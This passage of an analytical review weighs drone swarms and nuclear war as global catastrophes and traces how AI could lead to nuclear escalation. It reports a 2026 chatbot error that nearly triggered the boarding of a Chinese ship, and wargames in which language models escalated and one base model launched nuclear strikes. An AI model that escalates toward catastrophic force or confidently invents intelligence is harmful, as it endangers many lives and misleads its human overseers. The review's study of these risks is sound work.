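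That forecast works out at 200 attack drones a year. In July President Zelensky said that Ukraine alone was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most of them seem to be FPV drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. In November RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* put this year's FPV output at 8 to 9 million, at least 40,000 times the forecast's yearly rate. The comparison is inexact, because Janes presumably had purpose-built military aircraft in mind, whereas an FPV is closer to a hobby drone with explosives attached.

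Other forecasts have been too high. Turchin cited a projection of 67 million consumer drones sold in 2021, but Maas and colleagues put actual sales in 2020 at around 5 million.

The argument about industrial capacity no longer holds. Maas and colleagues partly foresaw this when they wrote that attacks on a catastrophic scale could become possible if commercial supply chains switched to making weapons. Ten million drones would kill five million people if half of them succeeded, as Aguirre assumed. At the rate Ukraine achieves against soldiers, they would kill or wound about 370,000. Civilians are easier to hit than soldiers in trenches, but soldiers at the front are easier to reach because they are within a few dozen kilometres of their attackers.

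The rest of the argument still holds. Ukraine has shown that a country at war can build millions of drones, but not that anyone can deliver them to cities on several continents or that a state with missiles would want to. Most of the drones also still depend on a human pilot, with AI at most guiding the last part of the flight, so ten million drones would include far fewer autonomous weapons.

Maas and colleagues left some cases open. Swarms could spread chemical or biological agents, and the death toll would then depend mainly on the agent. They could attack nuclear power plants or other infrastructure that many countries rely on, although ordinary weapons could do that too. A government could also use them for genocide. The Future of Life Institute warns that software could select victims by ethnicity, language or clothing, and that this might leave those who give the orders with fewer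 scruples.

### Direct deaths in a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have already killed on a scale that drones have not. The bombs of 1945 killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, according to Maas and colleagues, and many later weapons were far more powerful. A single nuclear weapon used today might still not cause a global catastrophe, since it could kill hundreds of thousands of people rather than millions.

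Military planners have estimated the deaths from larger wars. In 1955 the US Strategic Air Command expected its attack on the Soviet Union to kill 60 million people. The American war plan of 1962 would have used the entire arsenal and killed about 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, later recalled that projections including fallout on neutral countries and American allies reached up to 600 million deaths, about a fifth of the people then alive.

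States now have about 12,000 nuclear warheads, far fewer than at the height of the Cold War, but cities have grown. In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published scenarios for nuclear war in *Nature Food*. In the smallest, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, directly killing 27 million people. In the largest, the United States and Russia use 4,400 larger weapons, directly killing 360 million.

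Both totals are above ten million. But a war confined to South Asia would count as a global catastrophe only if it also killed many people elsewhere, so the dispute over nuclear winter matters for classifying smaller wars. A war between the United States and Russia would qualify on its direct deaths alone.

The estimates also assume that the attackers aim at cities or targets near them. The reader who criticised Aguirre's drone scenario noted that even a nuclear war might spare most cities. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, argues that a nuclear war's harm grows faster than the number of weapons used.

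### Nuclear winter and famine

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues warned the public that the fires after a nuclear war could change the climate. Burning cities would produce soot, and the heat of the fires would lift some of it into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out and it would block sunlight for years. Temperatures and rainfall would drop, harvests would fail, and people would starve even in countries that had not been bombed.

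The Reagan administration said in 1985 that it had "very little confidence" that anyone would soon be able to predict nuclear winter quantitatively. In private, some officials took the theory more seriously. Maas and colleagues quote a Defense Department employee who thought the government and scientists should be embarrassed that they hadn't considered the smoke before.

Modern climate models have strengthened the warning. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and colleagues argued that 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas would produce enough smoke to cripple world agriculture. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that American and Chinese production of maize and wheat would fall by about 20 to 40 percent in the first five years after such a war, putting as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. People who quote this figure often fail to distinguish those at risk from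 those who would die.

Xia, Robock and their colleagues estimated deaths from famine after a nuclear war. They ran a climate model with amounts of soot ranging from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, used the results in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed. With 5 million tonnes, about 250 million people would be without food by the end of the second year. The larger wars between India and Pakistan in the study would lead to more than two billion deaths, and a war between the United States and Russia to more than five billion. These totals assume that international food trade stops and that everyone the remaining food can't support dies.

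The main dispute is over the amount of soot, which Xia's group took as an input. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires that would follow an exchange of 100 nuclear weapons between India and Pakistan. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed too low to remain in the air for long, and the team concluded that a global nuclear winter was unlikely. Robock and others objected that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. A dense city centre holds much more fuel and might produce a firestorm, a single large fire with an updraught strong enough to carry soot very high. Reisner's team ran further simulations with more fuel and stood by its conclusion.

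Experiments cannot settle the question of nuclear winter, because they would require burning a modern city. Founders Pledge calls the science "shoddy" and names the release of soot and its rise into the stratosphere as major uncertainties. Its guide draws on the physicist James Scouras, who observed that research on nuclear weapons has favoured effects that are easy to measure, such as blast. The US National Academies reviewed the question in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) and found gaps in the evidence at every stage, from the fires to the effects on society. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

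Human behaviour adds further uncertainty. Governments might share food, feed people the grain that now goes to livestock, and plant hardier crops. They might also hoard, as many did on a small scale during past price rises. Depending on the soot and these choices, a large nuclear war could kill from several hundred million to several billion people. The Future of Life Institute wrote that such a war would most likely kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year. The lower end of that range already assumed severe indirect effects, and the upper end was close to the world's entire population.

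### Whether humanity would survive

Killing five billion people would leave about three billion alive. Some analyses that Maas and colleagues cite consider much higher death tolls. If more than 90 percent of humanity died, up to 800 million people would survive, and if more than 99.99 percent died, up to 800,000 would. These analyses still predict that the species would survive.

One reason to agree with them is that nuclear powers would aim at each other and at each other's allies, which are mostly in the northern hemisphere. In Xia's models, Australia and New Zealand could still feed their populations in most scenarios. Survivors there would have working towns and libraries, and some would know how to run farms and power stations. The cooling would also end, since soot falls out of the stratosphere within roughly a decade or two. To cause extinction, a war would have to kill every group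 that could sustain itself, including those on remote islands.

People who take the danger of extinction more seriously usually point to what comes afterwards, when a weakened population might decline gradually or a later disaster might wipe it out. Founders Pledge asks whether nuclear use would erode the norms against other weapons, such as strategic biological ones. Turchin thinks nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and drone swarms are each unlikely to cause extinction alone, and he expects the worst outcome from a world war in which states use all three. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, diseases would reach remote places, and drones would hunt people who had scattered.

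Survival also doesn't guarantee recovery. Survivors might rebuild a society with much worse prospects, or never rebuild an industrial one. Either outcome, if permanent, would still make the catastrophe existential. Scouras, in a review printed with the Founders Pledge guide, thought it unclear how many centuries a major nuclear war would set civilisation back. History offers little evidence about recovery, because no past society has collapsed on this scale and left libraries, scrap metal and nuclear waste behind.

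Nuclear war alone therefore seems unlikely to cause extinction, but whether it would cause permanent damage is less settled. Founders Pledge also judges that many nuclear wars would probably not be extinction risks. Maas and colleagues note that, under many people's ethics, the distinction hardly matters when billions have died. However, it matters a great deal to someone who ranks risks by their effect on all future generations.

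### What each candidate can reach

Drone swarms could plausibly kill tens of thousands of people in a single city within a few years, and a determined state might kill hundreds of thousands. A government that used them against its own people might kill more. A global catastrophe from swarms alone is physically possible, and industry could now supply the drones, but it would take a large and probably coordinated campaign by a state that had chosen swarms over better weapons. Turchin guessed that the chance of extinction by swarm was about 1 percent, and that it would require a chain of unlikely events ending in an accidental order to attack everyone.

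A large nuclear war would meet every threshold in use for a global catastrophe, even if it did not cause a nuclear winter. A regional war would qualify if it caused famine elsewhere. AI would contribute by making such a war more likely, for example by producing a false warning or by making a state fear losing its ability to retaliate.

Aguirre's arithmetic suggests that this contribution to the risk of nuclear war outweighs the direct danger from autonomous weapons. He cited estimates of between 0.5 and 20 percent for the chance of nuclear war between global powers over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, the additional expected deaths would number between 500,000 and about 150 million. The sceptical reader used middling values and got 40 million. He doubted that the weapons would raise the chance by as much as a tenth, but he accepted that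 escalation to nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects they had been arguing about.

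## Tracing how AI could lead to nuclear war

Aguirre assumed the figure of a tenth. Checking it requires working out how AI could cause a nuclear war, starting with the people and machines that would turn a warning into a launch.

### From sensor to launch order

A nuclear state would probably first learn of an attack from satellites that detect the heat of rising missiles, and then from radars that detect the missiles themselves. Computers combine the signals, and officers alert the leadership if they judge the signals to be genuine. Advisers then explain the options. A communications network carries the leader's order to submarines, aircraft and launch centres, where crews check that it is authentic before following it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and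 decide how to respond.

American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. AI could be added at any stage.

| Stage | What people do | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officers check satellite and radar signals | Sort the signals and estimate how likely an attack is |
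| Intelligence | Analysts look for signs that a rival is preparing to attack | Track the rival's launchers and submarines |
| Decision | Advisers present options and the leader chooses | Draft the options, or make the choice |
| Launch | Crews authenticate the order and fire | Assign targets, or fire a weapon that has no crew |

The same software would have different effects in different countries. Maas and colleagues point out that Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and that its nuclear command system doesn't support conventional operations, while other states use the same systems for both. The effect would also depend on how quickly a state plans to launch and how well new software works with decades-old equipment.

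### Four types of escalation

Maas and colleagues borrow a typology from the political scientist James Johnson, who separates intentional escalation from three unintentional kinds:

- **Intentional:** a state knowingly escalates to gain an advantage, for example because it thinks a first strike would destroy its rival's weapons.
- **Inadvertent:** a government uses nuclear weapons by mistake because its information is wrong.
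- **Accidental:** a launch happens without a deliberate and properly informed decision, through some mixture of human error, faulty machines and bad organisation.
- **Catalytic:** a third party provokes a war between two others by interfering with their nuclear command and control. The third party could be a state, a terrorist group or, in some scenarios, an AI agent.

The types overlap. A president who orders a launch after a false alarm has acted on wrong information, but one could also say the decision was not properly informed. The distinction still helps in choosing safeguards, because more accurate warnings won't stop a government that wants to strike first.

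Maas and colleagues describe six routes by which AI could lead to nuclear escalation: automated launch decisions, less time for decisions, AI in systems around nuclear command, corrupted information, cyberattacks, and threats to second-strike forces.

### Automated launch decisions

A state could let AI authorise a launch, or let it choose targets without human review after a leader has ordered one. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If it found none, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, on the assumption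 that the leaders were dead. Russia may still have some form of it in service.

Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, left an official in a bunker to decide whether to launch, although it is often described as a doomsday machine. Oliver Guest regards it as a safety measure in *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, a Rethink Priorities research sketch, because Soviet leaders who knew that someone would retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch hastily on an unreliable warning. He adds that published accounts disagree about how automated Perimeter was.

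For a fully automated system to start a war, a government would have to build it and switch it on, the system would have to mistake something for an attack, and people would have to fail to intervene in time. An officer with the authority to refuse and information from a separate source could prevent this. So could a rule that the system must wait for actual explosions, since it is harder to mistake something else for an explosion than for a missile on a radar screen.

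AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Political leaders trust their own judgement and are unlikely to give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, although public requests are weak evidence about secret programmes. There is also no data from past nuclear wars to train a system on. The United States and China have both said that humans should keep control.

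A milder form of delegation would give a single uncrewed submarine or bomber the authority to fire if a nuclear war seemed to have begun. Arguments that Russia's Poseidon or America's Raider might become such a weapon are very speculative, according to Guest. It seems more likely that a human would keep the formal authority and follow a machine's advice.

### Automation as a way to make threats believable

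*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) gives a reason why a leader might automate the launch decision anyway. A nuclear-armed rival may not believe a leader's threat, since carrying it out would be close to suicide. A computer would not hold back for that reason unless someone programmed it to. A leader who hands over the decision is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. Automation could appeal to a government that is losing a conventional war, or that expects an enemy to kill its leaders before they can retaliate.

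Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's attack.

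In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people who read about the automated threat rated the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. Among those who read about the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. In the second experiment, about 1,060 respondents were not told that a computer would make the final decision. They again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

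The third experiment surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom read both versions. The MPs were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat, but they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

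The evidence is suggestive but uneven. The public found the automated threat more credible but did not consistently give way to it. MPs did give way, although they found it no more credible. In the first experiment, more than two in five respondents supported defying Putin whichever version they read. Respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, whereas a real leader's hardest problem would be deciding whether to believe it. A state could hardly prove that its system was automatic without showing its enemies the code, and it would have a strong incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this, but argue that even a moderate suspicion that the system is automatic could influence a government.

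If this is right, a state could accept a risk of accidental war in order to make a deliberate threat. It would matter less that most leaders dislike the idea, because a single desperate government could create that risk.

### Shorter decision time and human judgement

AI could also rush leaders' decisions. Maas and colleagues expect it to speed up fighting and leave leaders less time to think. Leaders could also rush if they believe, even wrongly, that a rival's AI allows it to act very fast.

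AI Frontiers gives the example of boost-glide missiles, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences and so get much closer before anyone detects them. This could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. The article calls the missiles AI-enabled because of their guidance systems, but the delay in detection comes from their flight path. If older guidance software could fly a similar path, AI adds little to this danger.

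Having less time to decide can lead to war only if the leader also believes that an attack is coming and that waiting would mean losing the ability to retaliate. The main safeguard is a secure second-strike force, because a leader who can still retaliate after an attack doesn't have to decide in eight minutes. A policy against launching on a warning alone would help for the same reason.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin are less confident that leaders would decide well even with good information. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that AI could worsen ordinary weaknesses of judgement by sending leaders more reports than they can take in, some of them false or lacking context. One of these weaknesses is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

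Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops' lives. In one group, 31.6 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the war, and in a separate group, 27.6 percent preferred one that would kill two million. When researchers then showed people both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent, because killing 100,000 people looked moderate by comparison.

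The respondents had accurate casualty figures throughout, so better data would not have solved the problem. The result also gives some support to a concern in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), that commanders under pressure may choose from algorithm-generated menus of options. By listing an extreme option, the software could make a slightly less extreme one more attractive without recommending anything. But the experiment didn't involve AI or real leaders, and human advisers can write a misleading menu too. Advisers could reduce the danger by always including non-nuclear options and describing what each strike would do to the people it hits.

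### Systems around nuclear command

AI doesn't have to be part of nuclear command and control to affect it. Maas and colleagues mention AI in electricity grids, the computers that give access to intelligence, and the vehicles and aircraft that carry or guard warheads. Suppose software managing a power grid cuts the supply to a warning radar during a crisis. A war could follow if officers mistook the failure for sabotage and their leaders took that as the start of an attack. Backup power would keep the radar running, and other sensors or a call to the rival could clear up the misunderstanding.

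Conventional targeting may be a more serious problem. A system that proposes hundreds of targets could include a headquarters or missile base that also serves nuclear forces. The country under attack might conclude that its enemy was trying to disarm it. The Arms Control Association reports that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, which did not end in nuclear use. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, found experts worried that decisions about nuclear and conventional weapons are becoming harder to separate.

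Armed forces could program targeting software to exclude such sites if they know where the sites are. The Arms Control Association also proposes that nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

Rethink Priorities doubts that a flash war between autonomous weapons would turn nuclear. Nuclear powers have fought each other without using nuclear weapons, and autonomous weapons are most useful where communications are poor, so news of the clash would be slow to reach any nuclear system.

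### Corrupted information and cyberattacks

Forged videos and automated propaganda could mislead a government about what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. To cause a nuclear war, though, a forgery would have to convince a leader who also has satellites and radars. A fake video of a missile launch produces no heat signature or radar track. Forgeries could more easily make a crisis worse, for example by convincing the public that the enemy had massacred civilians, which would make it harder for a leader to compromise.

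A cyberattack could corrupt the sensors themselves. A terrorist group might make a country's warning system show a false attack, hoping the country would retaliate against another that hadn't attacked. This is the clearest case of catalytic escalation. Leaders who suspect hacking could also distrust a system that shows no attack and fear that missiles were coming undetected. For war to follow, leaders would still have to act without other evidence, so independent sensors and a way to contact the supposed attacker remain useful.

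Ordinary spying could also raise the risk of nuclear war. A hacker who breaks into a conventional military network may not know, or care, that nuclear forces also use it. The victim can't easily tell whether the hacker wants to steal information or block a launch order, and may not know who sent them.

AI makes attacks of this kind easier, but Maas and colleagues think it is unclear whether defenders will gain as much as attackers. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses first. Some nuclear systems also have little that can be hacked. British submarine captains, for example, carry letters with orders to follow after a nuclear attack.

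### How better tracking could tempt a state to strike first

A country's second-strike force can survive by being hard to find. Submarines hide in the ocean, and lorries or trains move missiles around on land. Missiles in silos stay in known places, so they have to survive by other means. Guest, writing for Rethink Priorities, guessed that threats to second-strike forces, including cyberattacks on the weapons, accounted for about 45 percent of the nuclear risk that AI adds. He attributed 30 percent to delegated launch, 20 percent to corrupted information and 5 percent to autonomous weapons, and he warned that these numbers did not come from a model.

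AI could make submarines and mobile missiles harder to hide. Autonomous drones can collect far more data than crewed ships and aircraft, and image recognition and similar software can search that data for the few signals that matter. The British navy plans to use hundreds of underwater drones with an AI system called Lura to track Russian submarines by their sound, according to the OECD's *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance* (2025). On land, the United States has worked on finding mobile missiles in North Korea, Iran and elsewhere, under plans that FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes as highly secret.

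A hypothetical case shows how tracking missiles might lead to war. Two rival states have nuclear weapons, and the weaker one keeps its missiles on lorries. The stronger one develops software that seems to find most of them. The stronger state may only want to protect itself, but the weaker one can't be sure. The weaker state might move its missiles more often, allow junior officers to fire them, or plan to launch as soon as it receives warning of an attack. Each step protects the missiles but also makes a mistake more dangerous.

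Then a crisis begins, and the weaker state sends its lorries out of their garages. The stronger state's software correctly detects the movement. The stronger state now has a reason to attack before the lorries scatter, and the weaker state has a reason to fire before it loses them. Slovic and Lin use a similar exercise, in which a worried official interprets launcher movements as possible preparations.

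The stronger state would be more tempted to strike first. Suppose each government scores the harm it would suffer from 0 for peace to 100 for absorbing a full first strike. The stronger state expects harm of 10 if it strikes first, because a few enemy missiles would survive. If it waits, it expects harm of 100 multiplied by the chance that the other side attacks, so striking first looks better once that chance exceeds 10 percent. The weaker state cannot disarm its rival and expects harm of 80 even if it strikes first, so it would need to be more than 80 percent sure that an attack was coming. If both sides had secure forces, each would suffer 100 whoever fired first, and neither would gain by striking first.

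Better tracking therefore tempts the stronger state before the weaker one. The weaker state knows this and becomes more afraid of an attack, which pushes its own estimate towards 80 percent. Neither government would actually decide by such a calculation, and both might refuse to kill millions of people whatever the result. But the spiral requires only that they believe the tracking works. Rethink Priorities asks researchers to be careful about promoting the idea, since a false belief that missiles are vulnerable could itself be dangerous.

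Several things could stop the sequence. The weaker state could hide its weapons better or put some of them on submarines. The stronger state could keep its tracking drones away from the weaker state's bases, where they might look like scouts for an attack. During the crisis, either government could explain its movements to the other.

### Technical objections to tracking

Disarming a country is much harder than finding a missile, because the attacker has to destroy almost every weapon at about the same time or the country may fire back with those that survive. If a country has 10 launchers and each has a 95 percent chance of being found and destroyed, independently of the others, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. With 100 launchers, the chance falls to 0.6 percent, and about five would survive on average. Tracking therefore threatens a small arsenal like North Korea's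 more than a large one like Russia's.

Submarines are even harder to track, because the oceans are so large that covering them might take an unfeasible number of sensors. Guest also notes that the United States was supposedly able to follow Soviet submarines from their bases for much of the Cold War without this leading to nuclear strikes. But if Soviet leaders didn't know how well the Americans were tracking their submarines, the case is weaker evidence of what a frightened government would do.

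Maas and colleagues cite another objection, that a shortage of reliable pictures of mobile launchers for training would remain an obstacle to using image recognition for nuclear targeting. This objection looks weaker now. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes software that detects changes and follows launchers and vessels as mature technology that American forces have been slow to adopt. But SCSP is pressing for faster adoption, so it has a reason to be optimistic, and following a launcher in clear images is easier than keeping track of every launcher despite clouds, tunnels and decoys.

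In this year's war with Iran, American drones loitered over the country to find and destroy hidden missiles and drones. According to AI Frontiers, that contest lasted for months, whereas a disarming nuclear strike would have only minutes to destroy its targets.

Finally, a state that lost faith in its submarines could rely more on silos, which don't depend on hiding. Guest thinks this would create a different danger, because missiles in known positions encourage a policy of launching on warning.

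These objections make a successful disarming strike against a large nuclear power unlikely in the near future. But a government could still wrongly believe that one is possible, and a state with a small arsenal could still become less secure.

### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

The same technology could prevent some wars. Agahi expects advances in AI to improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. Schwartz and Horowitz report a similar argument from optimists about nuclear automation, but they say AI would help less against a rival with a small arsenal, since there would be less data to process. Tracking software could also reassure a government by showing that a rival's launchers are still in their garages, which would make a rumour of an attack easier to dismiss. Rethink Priorities was not convinced by an article arguing that AI could strengthen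 nuclear stability, but noted that NATO's director for nuclear policy had co-written it.

Fewer false alarms would be valuable, because nearly all nuclear alarms are false. If a warning system raised one false alarm a year and a real attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the system would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, even if it never missed one. An AI system that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms would still leave about 100 for every real attack.

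Officers might be less suspicious of the remaining alarms, because they would have seen the machine be right for years instead of making dozens of mistakes. Suppose they would wrongly believe 1 in 1,000 of the old system's false alarms and 1 in 50 of the new one's. Over ten years, the old system would produce ten false alarms, with a 1 percent chance that officers believed at least one. The new system would produce one, with a 2 percent chance that they believed it. The more accurate system would be twice as dangerous, unless officers also had a separate source of information and were trained to doubt the machine.

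## Testing the escalation argument against incidents and simulated crises

The false-alarm calculation depended on a guess about how readily officers would believe a machine. Evidence on that question comes from one incident this year and from experiments with people. Researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play out simulated crises.

### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran this spring, an intelligence report went round the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, in an exclusive by Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The shipping news site gCaptain summarised CNN's account in Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, which gives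 this sequence:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off.
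5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN's story relies on four unnamed people. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of them described the plan to board the ship and the other two said aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot confused two similar pieces of equipment or invented the cargo.

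If the sources are right, a false statement from a chatbot got past the analyst, the people who read the report and the people who began planning the operation. The second use of AI probably made this easier, because a report in the usual format looks as though a colleague has already checked it, unlike a chatbot's answer on a screen. Schuler adds that the military has no single standard for verifying information that AI produces. No autonomous weapon took part, and the chatbot didn't recommend a boarding. Of the six routes to nuclear war, the incident comes closest to corrupted information, although no enemy planted the false statement.

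The incident is much weaker evidence that a war nearly happened. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) went further, claiming that the incident could have led to human extinction, and complained that people worried about rogue AI had ignored it. Extinction would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, the two countries to keep fighting, and one of them to use nuclear weapons. The officials stopped the operation before the boarding.

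An older case suggests that the second step was far from certain. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, and when inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia they found no such chemicals. China protested angrily, but nobody fired. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. The Yinhe case also shows that American intelligence could be wrong about a Chinese ship without using a chatbot. Estimating how much AI added to the danger would require knowing how often analysts make the same kind of mistake without it.

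### A false alarm in 1979

Petrov's false alarm of 1983 began with a satellite, but an American one in 1979 is closer to the ship incident because it began with wrong information in a trusted format. On 9 November that year, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training exercise and had somehow got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. Officers then checked directly with the satellites and radars, found no sign of missiles, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes.

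In both cases, aircraft were already flying when people caught the error by going back to the original evidence. The NORAD officers had far less time but a better way to check, because they had several sensors independent of the faulty display and procedures that required them to consult those sensors. A cargo ship moves slowly enough that officials in 2026 presumably had hours. But Schuler doesn't mention any rule that required them to re-examine the intelligence, and they might not have done so if the report had been about something more routine.

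The comparison suggests that protection from a false warning depends on having an independent source to check it against, as well as time. An officer with six minutes and an independent radar may be more likely to recognize a false warning than one with six hours and a second report that draws on the same chatbot as the first.

Neither case can be used to estimate how often such errors occur, because near misses become public only when people notice the error and later talk about it. Analysts may have discarded hundreds of false chatbot answers this year before anyone else saw them, and commanders may have acted on others without learning that they were false.

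### AI targeting in the war with Iran

There is less evidence about how the United States used AI to choose targets in the same war. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) cites media reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude during operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. During a dispute over Anthropic's restrictions, the Pentagon cancelled the company's contract and turned to OpenAI.

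These reports show that a model was in use during the operations, but not whether it found the targets, translated intercepts or drafted summaries. These tasks carry very different risks. A mistranslation could mislead a commander as badly as a misidentified target, but more people would handle it first. The reports also can't show whether AI made the war more likely to spread, since that would require comparing what happened with how commanders would have fought without it.

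The other side had access to the same technology. Schuler reports that Anthropic said in September that it had stopped someone linked to Iran from using Claude to gather material for targeting the US Navy. The user had built software that tracked ships from public information, including transponder signals and satellite images.

Some senior officers have urged their colleagues to slow down. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) names Admiral Frank Bradley among them. Bradley heads Special Operations Command, where the analyst in the ship incident worked.

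### Experiments on trust in machines

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly among pilots and doctors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports one of the few large experiments on a security task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

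If soldiers behave in the same way, a short training course could make some of them trust AI more without making them better judges of it. Many of the people the Pentagon has given chatbots to will know only a little about AI. But the participants were ordinary adults whose mistakes had no consequences, whereas intelligence officers are trained to be sceptical and have colleagues who may disagree with them.

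In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 specialists from the military, intelligence agencies, government and universities. Working in 48 teams, they advised the president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The researchers told some teams that a new AI-enabled weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Neither difference had a significant effect on the rules the teams recommended for using the weapon.

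The result suggests that experts may not adjust their reliance on a system when they learn how reliable it is, although an experiment with only 48 teams could have missed a moderate effect. This isn't automation bias in the strict sense, because the teams weren't following a machine's advice against other evidence.

Research on chatbots outside the military has found similar effects. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton business school researchers found people relying on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes a Princeton study in which talking to a popular chatbot raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst with a suspicion about a ship could easily become more certain of it after consulting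 a chatbot.

### The first wargames between language models

The experiments above concern people who believe a machine. Other researchers study what the machine would advise or do in a crisis. The usual starting point is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model govern eight invented countries, loosely based on real ones, for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could take up to three of 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear attack, and send messages to the others. Another model then described the consequences.

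The researchers tested five models in three situations, one of which began without any conflict, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and averaged the scores across countries. All five models escalated at first, and every model built up its military. In some runs, the score rose by more than half in a single day. In the situation without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

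Nuclear attacks made up between 0 and 0.21 percent of the actions of the four models that had gone through safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. For GPT-4-Base, a version without that training, the figure was about 7 percent, and one explanation it generated was "We have it! Let's use it."

GPT-3.5's countries launched an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulated fortnight. These attacks made up only 0.2% of their actions, because the countries took nearly 600 actions in a typical game. The percentage alone could make the attacks seem negligible.

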